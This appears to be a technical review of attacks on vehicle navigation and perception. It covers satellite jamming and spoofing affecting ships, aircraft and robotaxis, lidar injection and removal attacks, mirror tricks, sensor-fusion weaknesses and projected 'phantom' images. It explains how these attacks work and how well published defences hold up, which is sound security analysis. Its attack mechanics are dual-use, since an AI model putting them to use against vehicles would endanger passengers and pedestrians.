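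Interference appears to have affected 1,000 or more vessels of all kinds on a typical bad day, including several hundred cargo ships. *GPS Jamming in Strait of Hormuz Raises Maritime Safety Concerns* (Schuler, 2025) had already reported about 970 ships a day during the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025. The interference continued long after March. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) put the figure at up to 1,000 a day in November.

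The Gulf states may have caused much of the interference, although Harding's headline attributes it to Iran. Ramsey Faragher, chief executive of the Royal Institute of Navigation, told Lloyd's List in March that the most likely source was neighbouring countries trying to stop Iranian strikes. He also thought Iran was trying to stop others from using the strait. By then, Lloyd's List had recorded about 600 incidents off the UAE and just over 80 off Iran. The difference fits Faragher's explanation, although it may partly reflect where ships were waiting.

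Traffic through the strait fell from a usual 138 vessels a day to single digits. JMIC attributed the fall to the danger of attack and the caution of owners and insurers, so interference was not the main reason. Accidents are also hard to attribute to interference. Two tankers collided near the strait during the interference of June 2025, but the UAE's energy ministry blamed a navigational mistake and did not link the collision to the interference, according to LBC's *Navigational mistake led to oil tanker collision near Strait of Hormuz*.

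### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

The container ship MSC Antonia was sailing from Sudan to the Saudi port of Jeddah on 10 May 2025 when it ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, south of the port. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reported that nobody was hurt and that tracking data showed abnormal positions before the ship ran aground.

Within days of the containership MSC Antonia's grounding near Jeddah, two tracking companies blamed interference. Windward said spoofing was the likely cause (Schuler, 2025, *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port*). Pole Star Global concluded that fake signals had given the crew inaccurate positions (Schuler, 2025, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*). Pole Star called this jamming, but it described spoofing.

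No official investigation report appears to be public, so "confirms" is too strong. AIS data can show that a ship broadcast a false position, but not whether the officers on the bridge were steering by it or what they saw on radar and through the windows. Windward also reported that false jumps in ships' positions averaged 6,300 kilometres in early 2025. A crew would notice a jump that large at once, so a false position that put a ship on a shoal would probably have to be wrong by a much smaller, more believable distance. Spoofing is a plausible cause of the grounding, but only an investigation with access to the ship's records and crew could establish it.

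### False positions in the cockpit

Aviation figures are difficult to compare because they measure different things. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, put spoofing reports at an average of 900 a day worldwide in June 2025, according to *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S* by FlightSafety, a pilot-training company. RTÉ's *Why planes are getting 'lost' due to GPS spoofing and jamming* cites industry data that combine jamming and spoofing, with more than 430,000 incidents in 2024 and 700 to 1,350 affected flights a day. It does not define an incident, but the total averages about 1,175 a day, so an incident may mean roughly one affected flight.

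RTÉ also cites a safety report by the International Air Transport Association, an airline trade body, which found that incidents rose 193% between 2023 and 2025. Incidents are clearly increasing, although it is unclear how they are defined.

Many maps of interference use the navigation integrity category, a value that aircraft broadcast with their position to indicate how large an error it might contain. Jamming usually lowers this value, but successful spoofing may leave it high because the receiver computes a consistent but wrong position. Counting low values is therefore a better way to find jamming than to find the most effective spoofing.

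**False terrain warnings.** Airliners carry a system that compares the aircraft's position and height with a stored map of the ground and sounds a "pull up" warning if it predicts a collision. During a descent, a false position can trigger this warning by placing the aircraft among hills that are actually far away. An airliner cruising at 11,000 metres is higher than any mountain, so a false warning there requires a false height as well. Many of these systems also use height from GPS, and if the false signals correspond to a point near sea level, the system can calculate that a cruising aircraft is about to hit the ground.

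Pilots learn to obey this warning immediately, so a false one can cause an abrupt, unnecessary climb. Repeated false warnings are also dangerous, because a crew may switch the system off or hesitate when a warning is real.

Spoofing can continue to affect an aircraft after it has left the area. The receiver may have stored a false time or false satellite data, which can keep it from picking up the real signals again. Some aircraft also use GPS to correct their inertial position, so a false GPS position can corrupt the inertial position that pilots would otherwise fall back on. Crews can sometimes restore the equipment in flight, but it sometimes has to be reset on the ground.

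At Jammertest, held for a week each September on the Arctic island of Andøya, Norwegian authorities jam and spoof satellite signals so that companies and public agencies can test their equipment. In 2024, a rescue helicopter and a small aeroplane flew there under false signals. TechSpot reported in September 2026 that tracking screens showed the helicopter making tight, overlapping turns and the aeroplane following sharp, unnatural patterns, and that neither track matched the real flight. Its account gives no measured position error and does not describe the cockpit warnings.

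A helicopter from the Norwegian Air Ambulance Foundation also took part in 2025. It carried equipment that recorded how its instruments responded to jamming, according to *The invisible war*, from Norway's defence research institute (FFI). The researchers want to use the data to build a tool that warns pilots of jamming.

Another test in 2024 showed that spoofing can be gradual. Over about 40 minutes, a team led by Harald Hauglin of the Norwegian Metrology Service moved the displayed position of a fixed site into the Norwegian Sea. The team also tracked the difference, in nanoseconds, between a satellite-timed clock and a reference clock connected by optical fibre to a receiver outside the test area. Power grids and mobile networks rely on satellite time, and an error that grows slowly may not trigger their backups.

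### The New Mexico air ambulance

A fatal crash in 2026 involved GPS jamming that may have been a precaution against spoofing. Shortly after midnight on 14 May, a Beech C90 air ambulance hit the Capitan Mountains in New Mexico, killing both pilots and two flight nurses. The plane was flying from Roswell to Ruidoso to collect a patient while the US military was jamming GPS across the region. The crew's briefing had included a notice that GPS might be unavailable.

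According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about eight minutes after take-off a pilot told the controller that the aircraft had lost GPS and asked for a heading. The pilot first requested an approach that relies on GPS, then switched to one guided by radio transmitters on the ground. Air traffic control asked the military to stop, and by 00:07 the aircraft's position broadcasts had returned to their normal rate.

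A minute later the crew reported seeing Ruidoso, about 31 miles away, and the controller cleared them for a visual approach. At about 00:10 air traffic control told the military that it could resume jamming, and the position broadcasts became sparse again. The night was clear but moonless, and mountains more than 10,200 feet high lay between the aircraft and the airport. The aircraft descended towards them and struck the ground at about 9,950 feet, just after 00:15.

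The NTSB has not assigned a cause. Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, reported that the final report would come in 2027 and that experts thought the pilots should have been able to land using ground-based navigation or by sight. Ground-based navigation may have been less available than this suggests, because Ruidoso's automated weather station was out of service and the instructions for both of the airport's instrument approaches prohibit their use without a local altimeter setting. The preliminary report does not specify whether the crew had another source for that setting.

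Two other sources describe the role of jamming more strongly than the NTSB does. A bulletin in the US Department of the Interior's safety notice series *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) says jamming "may have contributed" to the loss of navigation capability. The University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) calls this the first NTSB report to cite GPS jamming as a factor, which goes beyond what the preliminary report says. Jamming plainly disrupted the flight, but its contribution to the collision is less certain because the crew had by then chosen to fly by sight. The NTSB report also does not mention whether the aircraft had a working terrain warning system, which could have lost position data because of the jamming.

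Humphreys, who has taken part in GPS tests at the nearby White Sands Missile Range, offered a likely reason for the jamming. Some tests there use false signals, and the Army placed powerful jammers around the range to drown them out before they could mislead civilian aircraft. A crew that knows it has lost GPS is usually safer than one that follows a false position, provided it has another way to navigate and is ready to use it. The crews of three other aircraft told the same controller that they had lost GPS, and one of them had trouble identifying a ground beacon and needed extra help.

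### Cars and robotaxis

For most drivers in the Gulf, false positions were a nuisance. Dawn's report describes a woman in Dubai whose phone directed her along strange roads until she returned to a main road and followed the signs. A delivery driver said a 10-to-15-minute trip had taken 30 minutes. A human driver uses satellite navigation to choose a route and eyesight to stay on the road, so a false position normally leads to a wrong turn rather than a crash.

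Spoofing can have more serious consequences when driver assistance software acts on the route itself. In June 2019 Regulus Cyber, an Israeli company that sold protection against satellite spoofing, said it had spoofed the satellite navigation of a Tesla Model 3 in a road test. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, a feature that could take motorway exits along a planned route. According to Regulus, the false signals made the car calculate that it was near its exit when it was still some miles away, and it slowed down, signalled and turned off the road at the wrong place.

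Tesla dismissed the report as marketing but accepted that spoofing can affect any product that uses public GPS signals. Regulus had a clear commercial interest, controlled the test and chose what to publish. The test is still credible evidence that a false position could trigger a wrong manoeuvre in that software. It does not show how often the attack would succeed or how a current Tesla would respond.

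A robotaxi can check a satellite position much more precisely than a ship can. Its software matches the kerbs, walls and poles in the lidar data with a stored map. A common way to test a new satellite reading is to divide its disagreement with the expected position by the combined uncertainty of the two:

disagreement score = |satellite position − expected position| ÷ √(satellite uncertainty² + expected uncertainty²)

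The software rejects a reading whose score is too high, often above about three. Suppose a false signal shifts the reported position by 50 metres, and satellite readings normally have an uncertainty of 2 metres. If a car's lidar gives its position to within 0.1 metres, the score is about 25 and the software discards the reading. A ship that knows its position only to within 500 metres would get a score of 0.1 and accept the same reading.

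Autogo, a robotaxi operator in Abu Dhabi, says its cars make this kind of comparison. It began commercial service on Yas Island on 13 March 2026, two weeks into the war. Omar Hanif Al Qassim of K2, Autogo's parent company, told The National that the cars check GPS against cameras and lidar in real time. When they detect an anomaly, he said, the system "automatically discards the false signal" and continues using the remaining sensors.

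The design is plausible, but the evidence that it worked comes from the operator. The National's reporter took one ride, and the safety officer on board never touched the steering wheel. The article does not report whether there was interference during that ride. It also gives no figures for rejected signals, position errors, or interventions by safety officers or the remote command centre. Independent data on these points would make the evidence much stronger.

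Another company, WeRide, suspended its robotaxis in Dubai that month. Reuters' *WeRide suspends robotaxi fleet in Dubai as Iran conflict widens* links the decision to the war and does not mention satellite interference. WeRide kept its fleets in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh running, so the Dubai suspension is not evidence that spoofing caused its cars to fail.

### Defences now in service

**Inertial navigation** is standard on airliners. Its position estimate typically drifts by about a nautical mile in an hour, so it is accurate enough for crossing a region of interference but not for landing. It protects the aircraft only if the software has kept false GPS corrections out of it. Pilots already use ground beacons, which can correct the drift, though the New Mexico case suggests that some crews are out of practice with them.

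**Newer civilian signals** are being broadcast, but many ships and aircraft cannot use them. Humphreys said in the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) that many ships, and the built-in GPS receiver of every aircraft flying today, receive only the original civilian GPS signal. He called the aircraft receivers' technology 15 years out of date and blamed slow, conservative FAA certification.

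Receivers that use several frequencies and satellite systems are harder to deceive, because an attacker has to forge more signals and keep them consistent, but they can still be fooled. Many modern phones use the newer signals, yet phones in Dubai still showed their users' location as in the sea. The newer open GPS signals also carry no proof of who sent them.

**Authentication** addresses that gap. Galileo has offered message authentication since 2025, free to anyone with a suitable receiver. Each satellite computes a code with a secret key and adds it to its navigation message. The system publishes the key later, and the receiver uses it to check the code. A forger cannot compute a valid code in time because the key is still secret when the message goes out.

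This proves that the message came from Galileo, but not when the signal left the satellite, so someone who captures a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it late can still cause a position error. Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service addresses this by encrypting the part of the signal that receivers use to measure distance.

Five satellites transmitted the new signal for two hours on 16 September 2026, and receivers at Jammertest and in the Netherlands computed their positions from it, according to the European Space Agency (ESA) in *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026). The service is not yet operational, and validation is due in 2027. ESA expects the two services together to defeat "a wide range of spoofing attacks", though not necessarily all of them.

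Jamming can also disrupt authentication. Saiful Islam and colleagues at the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute recorded real interference in eastern Estonia with a stationary receiver. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) reported that the receiver never lost its signals completely, but authentication failed for some satellites even though nobody was spoofing them, so a failed check does not prove spoofing. Designers have to decide whether the receiver should then discard the position, which may leave the crew without one, or keep using a signal it could not verify.

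**Human cross-checking** is the most widely available defence. JMIC advised crews in the Gulf to compare GPS with radar ranges and visual bearings and to put more people on the bridge in narrow waters. By November shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation, according to Harding. These checks work best near a coast, and they are not always fully independent of GPS, because some ships' radar equipment takes its timing from it.

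People can also dismiss a correct warning when they know the equipment is unreliable. The bulk carrier Rosco Poplar nearly grounded on the Great Barrier Reef in a case that involved a GPS malfunction but no spoofing. An operator ashore received an unusual grounding alert but judged it to be an error, so the pilot and crew did not get timely advice that the ship appeared to be near a reef, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef*.

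## False and erased objects in lidar

A robotaxi can detect and reject a false satellite position by checking it against lidar data, as Autogo says its cars do. Almost all robotaxi services also use lidar to detect vehicles and pedestrians, so an attacker who falsifies this data undermines both functions. Researchers first falsified lidar data in a laboratory in 2015, and in 2025 researchers did it to a car travelling at 60 km/h. Between those years, manufacturers introduced lidars that resist false objects well but do much less to stop attackers from erasing real ones.

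### How a foreign pulse becomes a point

A lidar converts the delay between each pulse and its reflection into a distance:

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the trip out and back. A reflection that arrives after 200 nanoseconds produces a point 30 metres away.

After each pulse, a lidar must keep detecting light for long enough to receive a reflection from its maximum range. In *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015), Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues put this time at about 1.33 microseconds for a sensor with a range of 200 metres. During that time, a basic lidar can't distinguish its own reflected light from light sent by someone else. A pulse that arrives after 100 nanoseconds produces a point at 15 metres, whether a parked van reflected it or somebody at the roadside fired it.

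To add an object, an attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire, then send pulses back to it with the right delays. Enough false points in the right places form a cluster that detection software may label as a car.

An attacker can erase an object because many lidars keep only the strongest return from each direction. A strong pulse from the attacker replaces the genuine reflection, so the point moves away from the real object. If most of an object's points move, the detector no longer finds it. The attacker does not need to control where the points go, so removal can work without precise timing.

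Researchers have called the crudest form of removal both spoofing and jamming, because the lidar accepts the attacker's pulses as genuine but the resulting points are too random to use. The software may then wrongly treat the failed measurement as empty road.

### From a laboratory wall to a moving car

Petit and colleagues placed a commercial automotive lidar one metre from a real wall. When they recorded its pulses and sent them back, the lidar reported echoes at 20 and 50 metres, where there was nothing. In a second experiment, they controlled the delay and produced several copies of the wall between 40 and 70 metres away. The sensor's tracking software classified the copies as large unknown objects, and occasionally as cars, but it could not follow them reliably. It identified one false wall as three new objects in less than half a second.

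The tests were stationary, and the team did not measure how far away the attack would work. Delays in their circuits kept the false objects at least 20 metres from the sensor. The team also established that this lidar's pulses carried no code identifying the sensor that sent them.

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) reports that spoofing attacks grew from about 10 false points in 2017 to 200 in 2020, and demonstrates an attack that produces more than 6,000. A real car close ahead produces roughly 2,000. An attacker with 200 points had to exploit a weakness in the detection software to make it accept a sparse cluster as a car, whereas 6,000 points were enough to reproduce the shape of a car or a person directly.

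Removal attacks have also been tested outside the laboratory. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) exploited a filter in driving software that discards points very close to the sensor, where measurements are unreliable. Their laser pulses shifted an obstacle's points into that zone, and the software deleted them. Against a car moving at 5 km/h, they removed 90% of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7%. Their outdoor tests reached 10 metres, and they showed the resulting collisions only in a simulator. The attack also had to be synchronised with the lidar, which is much harder with newer lidars.

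### Nine commercial lidars

Most of this work had used one older model, the Velodyne VLP-16. In February 2024, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues presented a study of nine commercial lidars. Three were first-generation models from 2016 and 2017, and six were newer, from 2019 to 2021. Each newer lidar had one of two features that manufacturers had added to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other.

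Randomised pulse timing varies the interval between a lidar's pulses, so an attacker can't predict when the next one will leave. A false pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds too early or too late puts its point 15 metres from the intended place. An attacker may still add false points to the data, but they will be scattered.

**Pulse fingerprinting** lets the lidar recognise its own light. Manufacturers do not publish the details, but the researchers' measurements suggest that the lidar sends a pair of pulses for each distance measurement and varies the gap between them. It accepts a return only if the gap matches, within some tolerance.

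The researchers measured how well they could add false points to seven of the nine lidars. They could draw a chosen shape on only one, the VLP-16. Randomised timing or fingerprinting prevented this on all the newer models. The other first-generation lidar in this test resisted because it fires two lasers at once. A foreign pulse reaches both receivers, so false points always appeared in pairs at the same distance. In a University of California news release by Bell, lead author Takami Sato said the method works only on first-generation lidars. That is correct, but it worked on just one of the two first-generation lidars tested this way.

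The newer lidars still registered some false points. One model with randomised timing registered 28, while another with the same feature registered more than 19,000. The fingerprinted model registered 113. The amount of randomisation matters so much that a buyer learns little from a data sheet that only lists randomised timing as a feature.

Randomised timing does not stop the removal attack, because the attacker does not need to predict when the lidar will fire. The team sent pulses more often than the lidar fired, so that at least one would arrive during every measurement in the affected area. The attack could remove more than 5,000 points, and the team used it to hide five real cars from a newer lidar. Fingerprinting was a much better defence, because the attack affected only about 2% of the points on the fingerprinted model.

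### The test at 60 km/h

Several of the same researchers then tried to attack a lidar on a moving car. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on a private road. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, while a roadside device tracked the lidar and fired at it from up to 110 metres away. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h, and measured how often detection software missed the pedestrian.

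The researchers tested removal on two newer lidars, each with its own detector. One lidar had randomised timing but no fingerprinting. The other had fingerprinting, which they tried to defeat by sending pulses so densely that some pairs would match the expected gap by chance. For example, if the spacing between pulses were ten times the lidar's tolerance, about one return in ten would match.

The table shows how often the software missed the pedestrian. The figures with the attack come from the runs at 60 km/h, and those without it are calculated from the team's reported detection rates.

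| Distance from pedestrian | Randomised timing, attack | Randomised timing, no attack | Fingerprinting, attack | Fingerprinting, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

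The study's main result, a removal success of at least 96% at distances down to 20 metres, is for the lidar without fingerprinting. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake to a stop, excluding reaction time. A half-second delay would add another eight metres, so a car that first detected the pedestrian at 20 metres would not stop in time. The attack was not noticeably less successful at higher speeds.

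The evidence for the attack on the fingerprinted lidar is weaker than the success rates suggest. The attack clearly worked beyond 40 metres, but it had no measurable effect between 20 and 30 metres, where the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without it. At the closest distances the software missed the pedestrian less often under attack, which shows how noisy some of these figures are. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attribute much of the drop to their own equipment, which sometimes failed to detect the lidar's light and so did not fire.

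The attack worked better in stationary tests, where it removed 96% of the points in the target area from one fingerprinted lidar and all of them from another. Detection software missed a real car 12 metres away in 98% of cases over 15 seconds. A third lidar's fingerprinting was so simple that the older attack defeated it.

In a separate test, the team used a small automated vehicle that had a first-generation lidar and ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV. With the attack, it failed to detect the mock car and drove into it. The team kept the speed to 5 km/h or less to avoid damaging the test site.

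The team also added a false wall in front of the same vehicle while it was travelling at up to 15 km/h. The vehicle stopped and stayed stopped until the attack ended. A flat wall needs less precise control over individual points than a car's outline does, which is probably why the attack worked on a lidar that had resisted attempts to inject chosen shapes in the earlier study. In the 60 km/h runs, the team added an average of about 1,000 false points to that model's data at 20 to 30 metres, but no automated system was driving.

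No test therefore combined high speed with automated driving. The device could also adjust its aim only from side to side, so it required a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height. The researchers reasonably reply that cars mostly reach high speeds on straight, flat roads and that others have already shown vertical tracking at low speed, but these points don't replace a test.

The larger gap is between Autoware on a development vehicle and a commercial robotaxi. In the collision test, Autoware detected objects simply by grouping nearby lidar points, and the paper does not describe a camera that could have contradicted the result. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that robotaxi companies may have their own countermeasures. Before publishing, they informed companies that use lidar.

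### Why lidars do not use stronger codes

A longer code should be harder to match than a gap between two pulses, but every extra pulse adds laser light that could enter somebody's eye. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues note that twice as many pulses at the same strength would double the average power. To stay within a safe limit, the manufacturer would have to make each pulse weaker or take fewer measurements.

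Weaker pulses shorten the lidar's range. The light that returns from a large matt surface falls roughly with the square of the distance, so halving the energy of each pulse reduces the maximum range to about 71% of its former value:

new range ≈ old range × √(new pulse energy ÷ old pulse energy)

The range of a 200-metre lidar would fall to 141 metres, before allowing for haze or dark surfaces. At motorway speed, this would considerably reduce warning time.

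Other defences also have drawbacks. Petit and colleagues pointed out that halving the time a lidar waits for echoes gives an attacker less time but also halves the sensor's range, from 200 metres to 100 for the one they tested. Measuring each direction four times would reveal foreign pulses that arrived at random, but it would reduce the scan rate from 50 per second to 12.5.

Even with a perfect code, a lidar that rejects a false return may have no reading if foreign light drowns out the genuine reflection. Rejecting the false return would still be a major improvement, because the software could detect that it had lost part of its view and use a fallback. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues recommend checks of this kind, and say that the random scatter their removal attacks produce should not be hard to detect. They suggest slowing down as a simple response, but regard the choice of fallback as an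 open problem.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer defence designed to recover the missing objects. A lidar records the strength of the returning light over time, picks a peak and discards the rest. The discarded signal often still contains the genuine reflection as a smaller peak. Many lidars also measure several directions at once. An attacker's beam is wide enough to reach all the receivers and leaves the same pattern in each, whereas genuine reflections differ because the lasers hit different surfaces.

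The team trained a neural network on simulated signals to separate the two kinds of peak. Working with Sony, they tested it on a lidar close to production that gave them access to the full signal. The network recovered 92% of the vehicles that the attack had hidden in stationary scenes, but only 73% in driving scenes. This is the best result so far against a flood of foreign pulses, but it requires a lidar that passes on data most sensors discard. Researchers at Keio University in Japan took part in this study, the nine-lidar study and the 60 km/h test, so confirmation by another laboratory would be valuable.

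### Mirrors

Some deceptions require no electronics. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used ordinary flat mirrors to redirect the lidar's own pulses. If a mirror sends a pulse away from the sensor, nothing comes back and a real object behind the mirror can vanish from the data. If the pulse bounces from the mirror to another object and returns the same way, the lidar adds up the whole path:

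measured distance = distance to mirror + distance from mirror to object

The lidar software calculates an object's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. If the pulse hits a mirror eight metres away and bounces to an object five metres from the mirror, the object appears to be 13 metres away, behind the mirror.

Yahia and colleagues measured these effects outdoors with a commercial lidar on a test vehicle, using a traffic cone as the object to hide. In tests on an automated vehicle running Autoware, they then found that false points from a mirror could lead to unnecessary emergency braking. They ran further scenarios in a simulator. As in the mock-car test, the vehicle was experimental and ran open-source driving software.

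Randomised timing and pulse fingerprinting would probably not help against a mirror, because they exclude pulses that the lidar did not send. A mirror reflects the lidar's own pulses, which return with the correct timing and code but from the wrong direction. A mirror is also far less flexible than a laser, because it has to be in place before the vehicle arrives and what it adds depends on what is in front of it.

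Robotics researchers have known for years that mirrors confuse lidars, and windows, wet roads and glossy cars can cause similar errors without any attacker.

### Whether a second sensor catches it

Sensor fusion can defend against an attacker who can interfere with only the lidar. If the lidar data shows a car ahead but the camera shows an empty road, the software can reject the false car.

How well this works depends on what the software does when the sensors disagree. Suppose that a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of real objects and each report a false object in 1% of empty scenes, and that their errors are independent. Two simple rules then give opposite results:

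| Rule | Ordinary misses | Ordinary false alarms | Attacker erases an object from lidar | Attacker adds an object to lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake only if both sensors report an object | About 2% | 0.01% | Always misses it | Brakes 1% of the time |
| Brake if either sensor reports an object | 0.01% | About 2% | Misses it 1% of the time | Always brakes |

The first rule protects only against false objects, and the second only against erased ones. Real fusion software instead weighs confidence scores and earlier observations, but its designers still have to decide how much weight to give a clear camera image of an object when the lidar detects nothing there.

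Cao and colleagues tested their removal attack on three systems that combine camera and lidar. The attack affected only the lidar, but the cameras did not make up for the loss, and the rate at which the systems detected obstacles fell by between 43% and 76%. These were research models, and a company could give its cameras more weight, but its vehicles would then brake unnecessarily more often.

Fusion initially did better against false objects. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first tested false lidar points with no counterpart in the camera image. Some fusion algorithms accepted the false object less than 1% of the time.

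The researchers then looked for false objects that would be consistent with the camera image. Because a camera does not measure distance directly, the same patch of pixels could be a car at many distances. If false lidar points lie in the same direction as a real car, the camera also shows a car there, and the data from the two sensors appear to match. The software may then place the car at the wrong distance, report an extra one or miss the real one.

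All eight perception algorithms they tested were vulnerable to this, including five that combined camera and lidar. A random cluster of points worked about as well as the outline of a car. The team also ran the attack over time in a simulator against Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and misled its tracking and control software.

Nearly all of the experiment's more than 75 million attack scenarios were alterations to recorded driving data. The researchers confirmed in short-range physical tests that existing equipment could place the false points. They also assumed that an attacker could choose roughly how far away the points would appear, but the nine-lidar study later found that randomised timing and fingerprinting remove most of that control. The Duke result therefore shows a serious weakness in the logic of fusion, but the attack would probably be much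 harder against a car with newer lidars.

A more ambitious attack would deceive the camera and lidar at once. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated the outcome by adding the same non-existent car or pedestrian to recorded camera images and lidar data. The software reported the false object in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%), including 88% of those with a false car and 83% of those with a false pedestrian.

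The 85.5% figure is weak evidence of how likely a physical attack is to succeed, because Khan and Hasan did not build or test one. They inserted copies of real objects from other recordings, which a working detector ought to recognise. They also don't report a test in which they altered only one sensor's data. That comparison matters because they used PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues list as a lidar-only detector. The figure may therefore mostly measure how well the detector recognises realistic lidar data. Still, if the sensors agree on a false object, fusion can't use disagreement between them to reject it.

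Relatively few researchers have studied attacks on sensor fusion. Most attacks in the survey by Khan and colleagues targeted a single type of sensor, and the survey found a lack of defences that check whether sensors agree. Adding more lidars may not help much. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues point out that lidars interfere with each other if they scan the same area, so only one lidar probably covers each part of the scene.

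A second source of data is useful if the attacker can't tamper with it in the same way. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used false lidar points to shift a vehicle's estimate of its own position. Their attack worked in cities and indoors, where the many fixed features had often defeated earlier methods. They also found that inertial sensors, which don't depend on incoming light, could detect the attack and reduce the position error. The attack matters for robotaxis that use lidar to check satellite positions, because the check fails if the lidar position is wrong too. Inertial sensors can show that the vehicle hasn't moved as the lidar data implies, but they can't detect whether a pedestrian is ahead.

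### Evidence from public roads

None of these lidar studies describes a hostile attack on a public road, but they are experiments and reviews of experiments, so this is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues wrote that they saw no major technical obstacle to using their system against automated vehicles on public roads. They suggested that someone might do this to damage the reputation of an automated driving service. A person who only wanted to stop a robotaxi would have much simpler options.

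An attack could also be hard to recognise afterwards. The laser light is invisible, most lidars discard the raw signal, and the operator holds whatever data remains. In the stored points, a well-shaped false object might look like an ordinary detection error. A flood of pulses should be easier to find because it leaves a distinctive random scatter, which operators could search for in their existing recordings.

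## Projected, displayed and worn images taken for real objects

A picture can be enough to deceive a camera, whereas deceiving a modern lidar takes fast electronics and careful aim. Researchers use the term "phantom" for a flat image, projected, displayed or worn, that a system takes for a real object or sign. In 2020, researchers used phantoms to make a Tesla brake for a pedestrian who wasn't there, and in 2024 a man in Arizona stopped Waymo robotaxis with a printed T-shirt. Neither trick required knowledge of the cars' software, because the pictures looked like the things they showed.

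### Why software reacts to a picture

A detector learns from labelled photographs which patterns of pixels go with a pedestrian or a stop sign. A picture of a pedestrian produces much the same pattern as a real one. Unless the designers add a separate check, the detector may give the picture a high score even if it is flat or in an implausible place.

Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022), in *bAdvertisement*, tested which clues the Mobileye 630 PRO ignored when reading road signs. The device is a commercial add-on camera that warns the driver but cannot brake or steer. On a closed road, the researchers drove it towards projected signs, some in their proper colours and some in colours that no real sign uses. The device accepted all of them, as well as signs projected onto the leaves of a tree. From these results, the team concluded that it classified signs by shape and ignored colour and surroundings.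 It also read a speed limit from a printed advertisement.

Similar mistakes happen without an attacker. The same paper describes one Tesla that slowed to a stop because it mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign, and another that tried to slow down because it mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light.

Checking for depth would expose a false pedestrian, but it is not enough to expose a false road sign, because real signs are flat too. Software can estimate depth from the way an object's image changes as the car moves. But the estimate takes several images and is least certain when the object is far away, which is when a fast car has to start braking.

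Designers also have good reason to make a car brake on weak evidence. If *p* is the probability that a detected object is real, braking is the better choice on average when

*p* × cost of hitting it > (1 − *p*) × cost of braking for nothing

If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car should brake whenever *p*, the probability that the pedestrian is real, is above about 0.1%. A phantom therefore does not have to be very convincing to stop the car. The calculation also assumes that *p* reflects how often such images show real pedestrians on ordinary roads, which is no longer true when an attacker supplies false ones.

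### The Tesla and Mobileye tests

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance system), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested a Mobileye 630 and a Tesla Model X. The Tesla tests covered two generations of driver-assistance hardware, HW 2.5 and HW 3. HW 2.5 was the newest version when the team first tested it and the second newest by the time Wired covered the work, according to Machine Learning Times' partial reprint of the Wired article, *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*.

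The team projected human figures onto a road, and road signs onto trees and other surfaces. The projections worked at night, when they were visible. Later, they hid road signs in an advertisement on a screen that stood in for a digital billboard.

| | Tesla Model X | Mobileye 630 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected image | Braked for a pedestrian | Reported a false speed limit |
| Sign in a displayed advertisement | Stopped in the road | Gave a false notification |
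| Display time that sufficed | 0.42 seconds | 0.125 seconds |

The display times come from *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, a digest summarising the Wired article. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*, an account of a 2021 talk by the researchers, gives nearly the same figures, 400 and 125 milliseconds. The paper's abstract describes phantoms that appear for "a few milliseconds", which understates the times considerably. At 60 km/h, a car travels about two metres in 0.125 seconds and seven metres in 0.42 seconds.

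As Kaspersky explains, driving systems wait before they react so that dirt on a lens does not trigger the brakes. The delay works well against random errors. If a detector wrongly reported a pedestrian in 1% of images, and the errors were independent, it would make the same mistake in three successive images only about once in a million. But a phantom appears in every image for as long as somebody displays it. Waiting longer forces the attacker to display the phantom for longer, but also delays braking for real pedestrians by the same amount.

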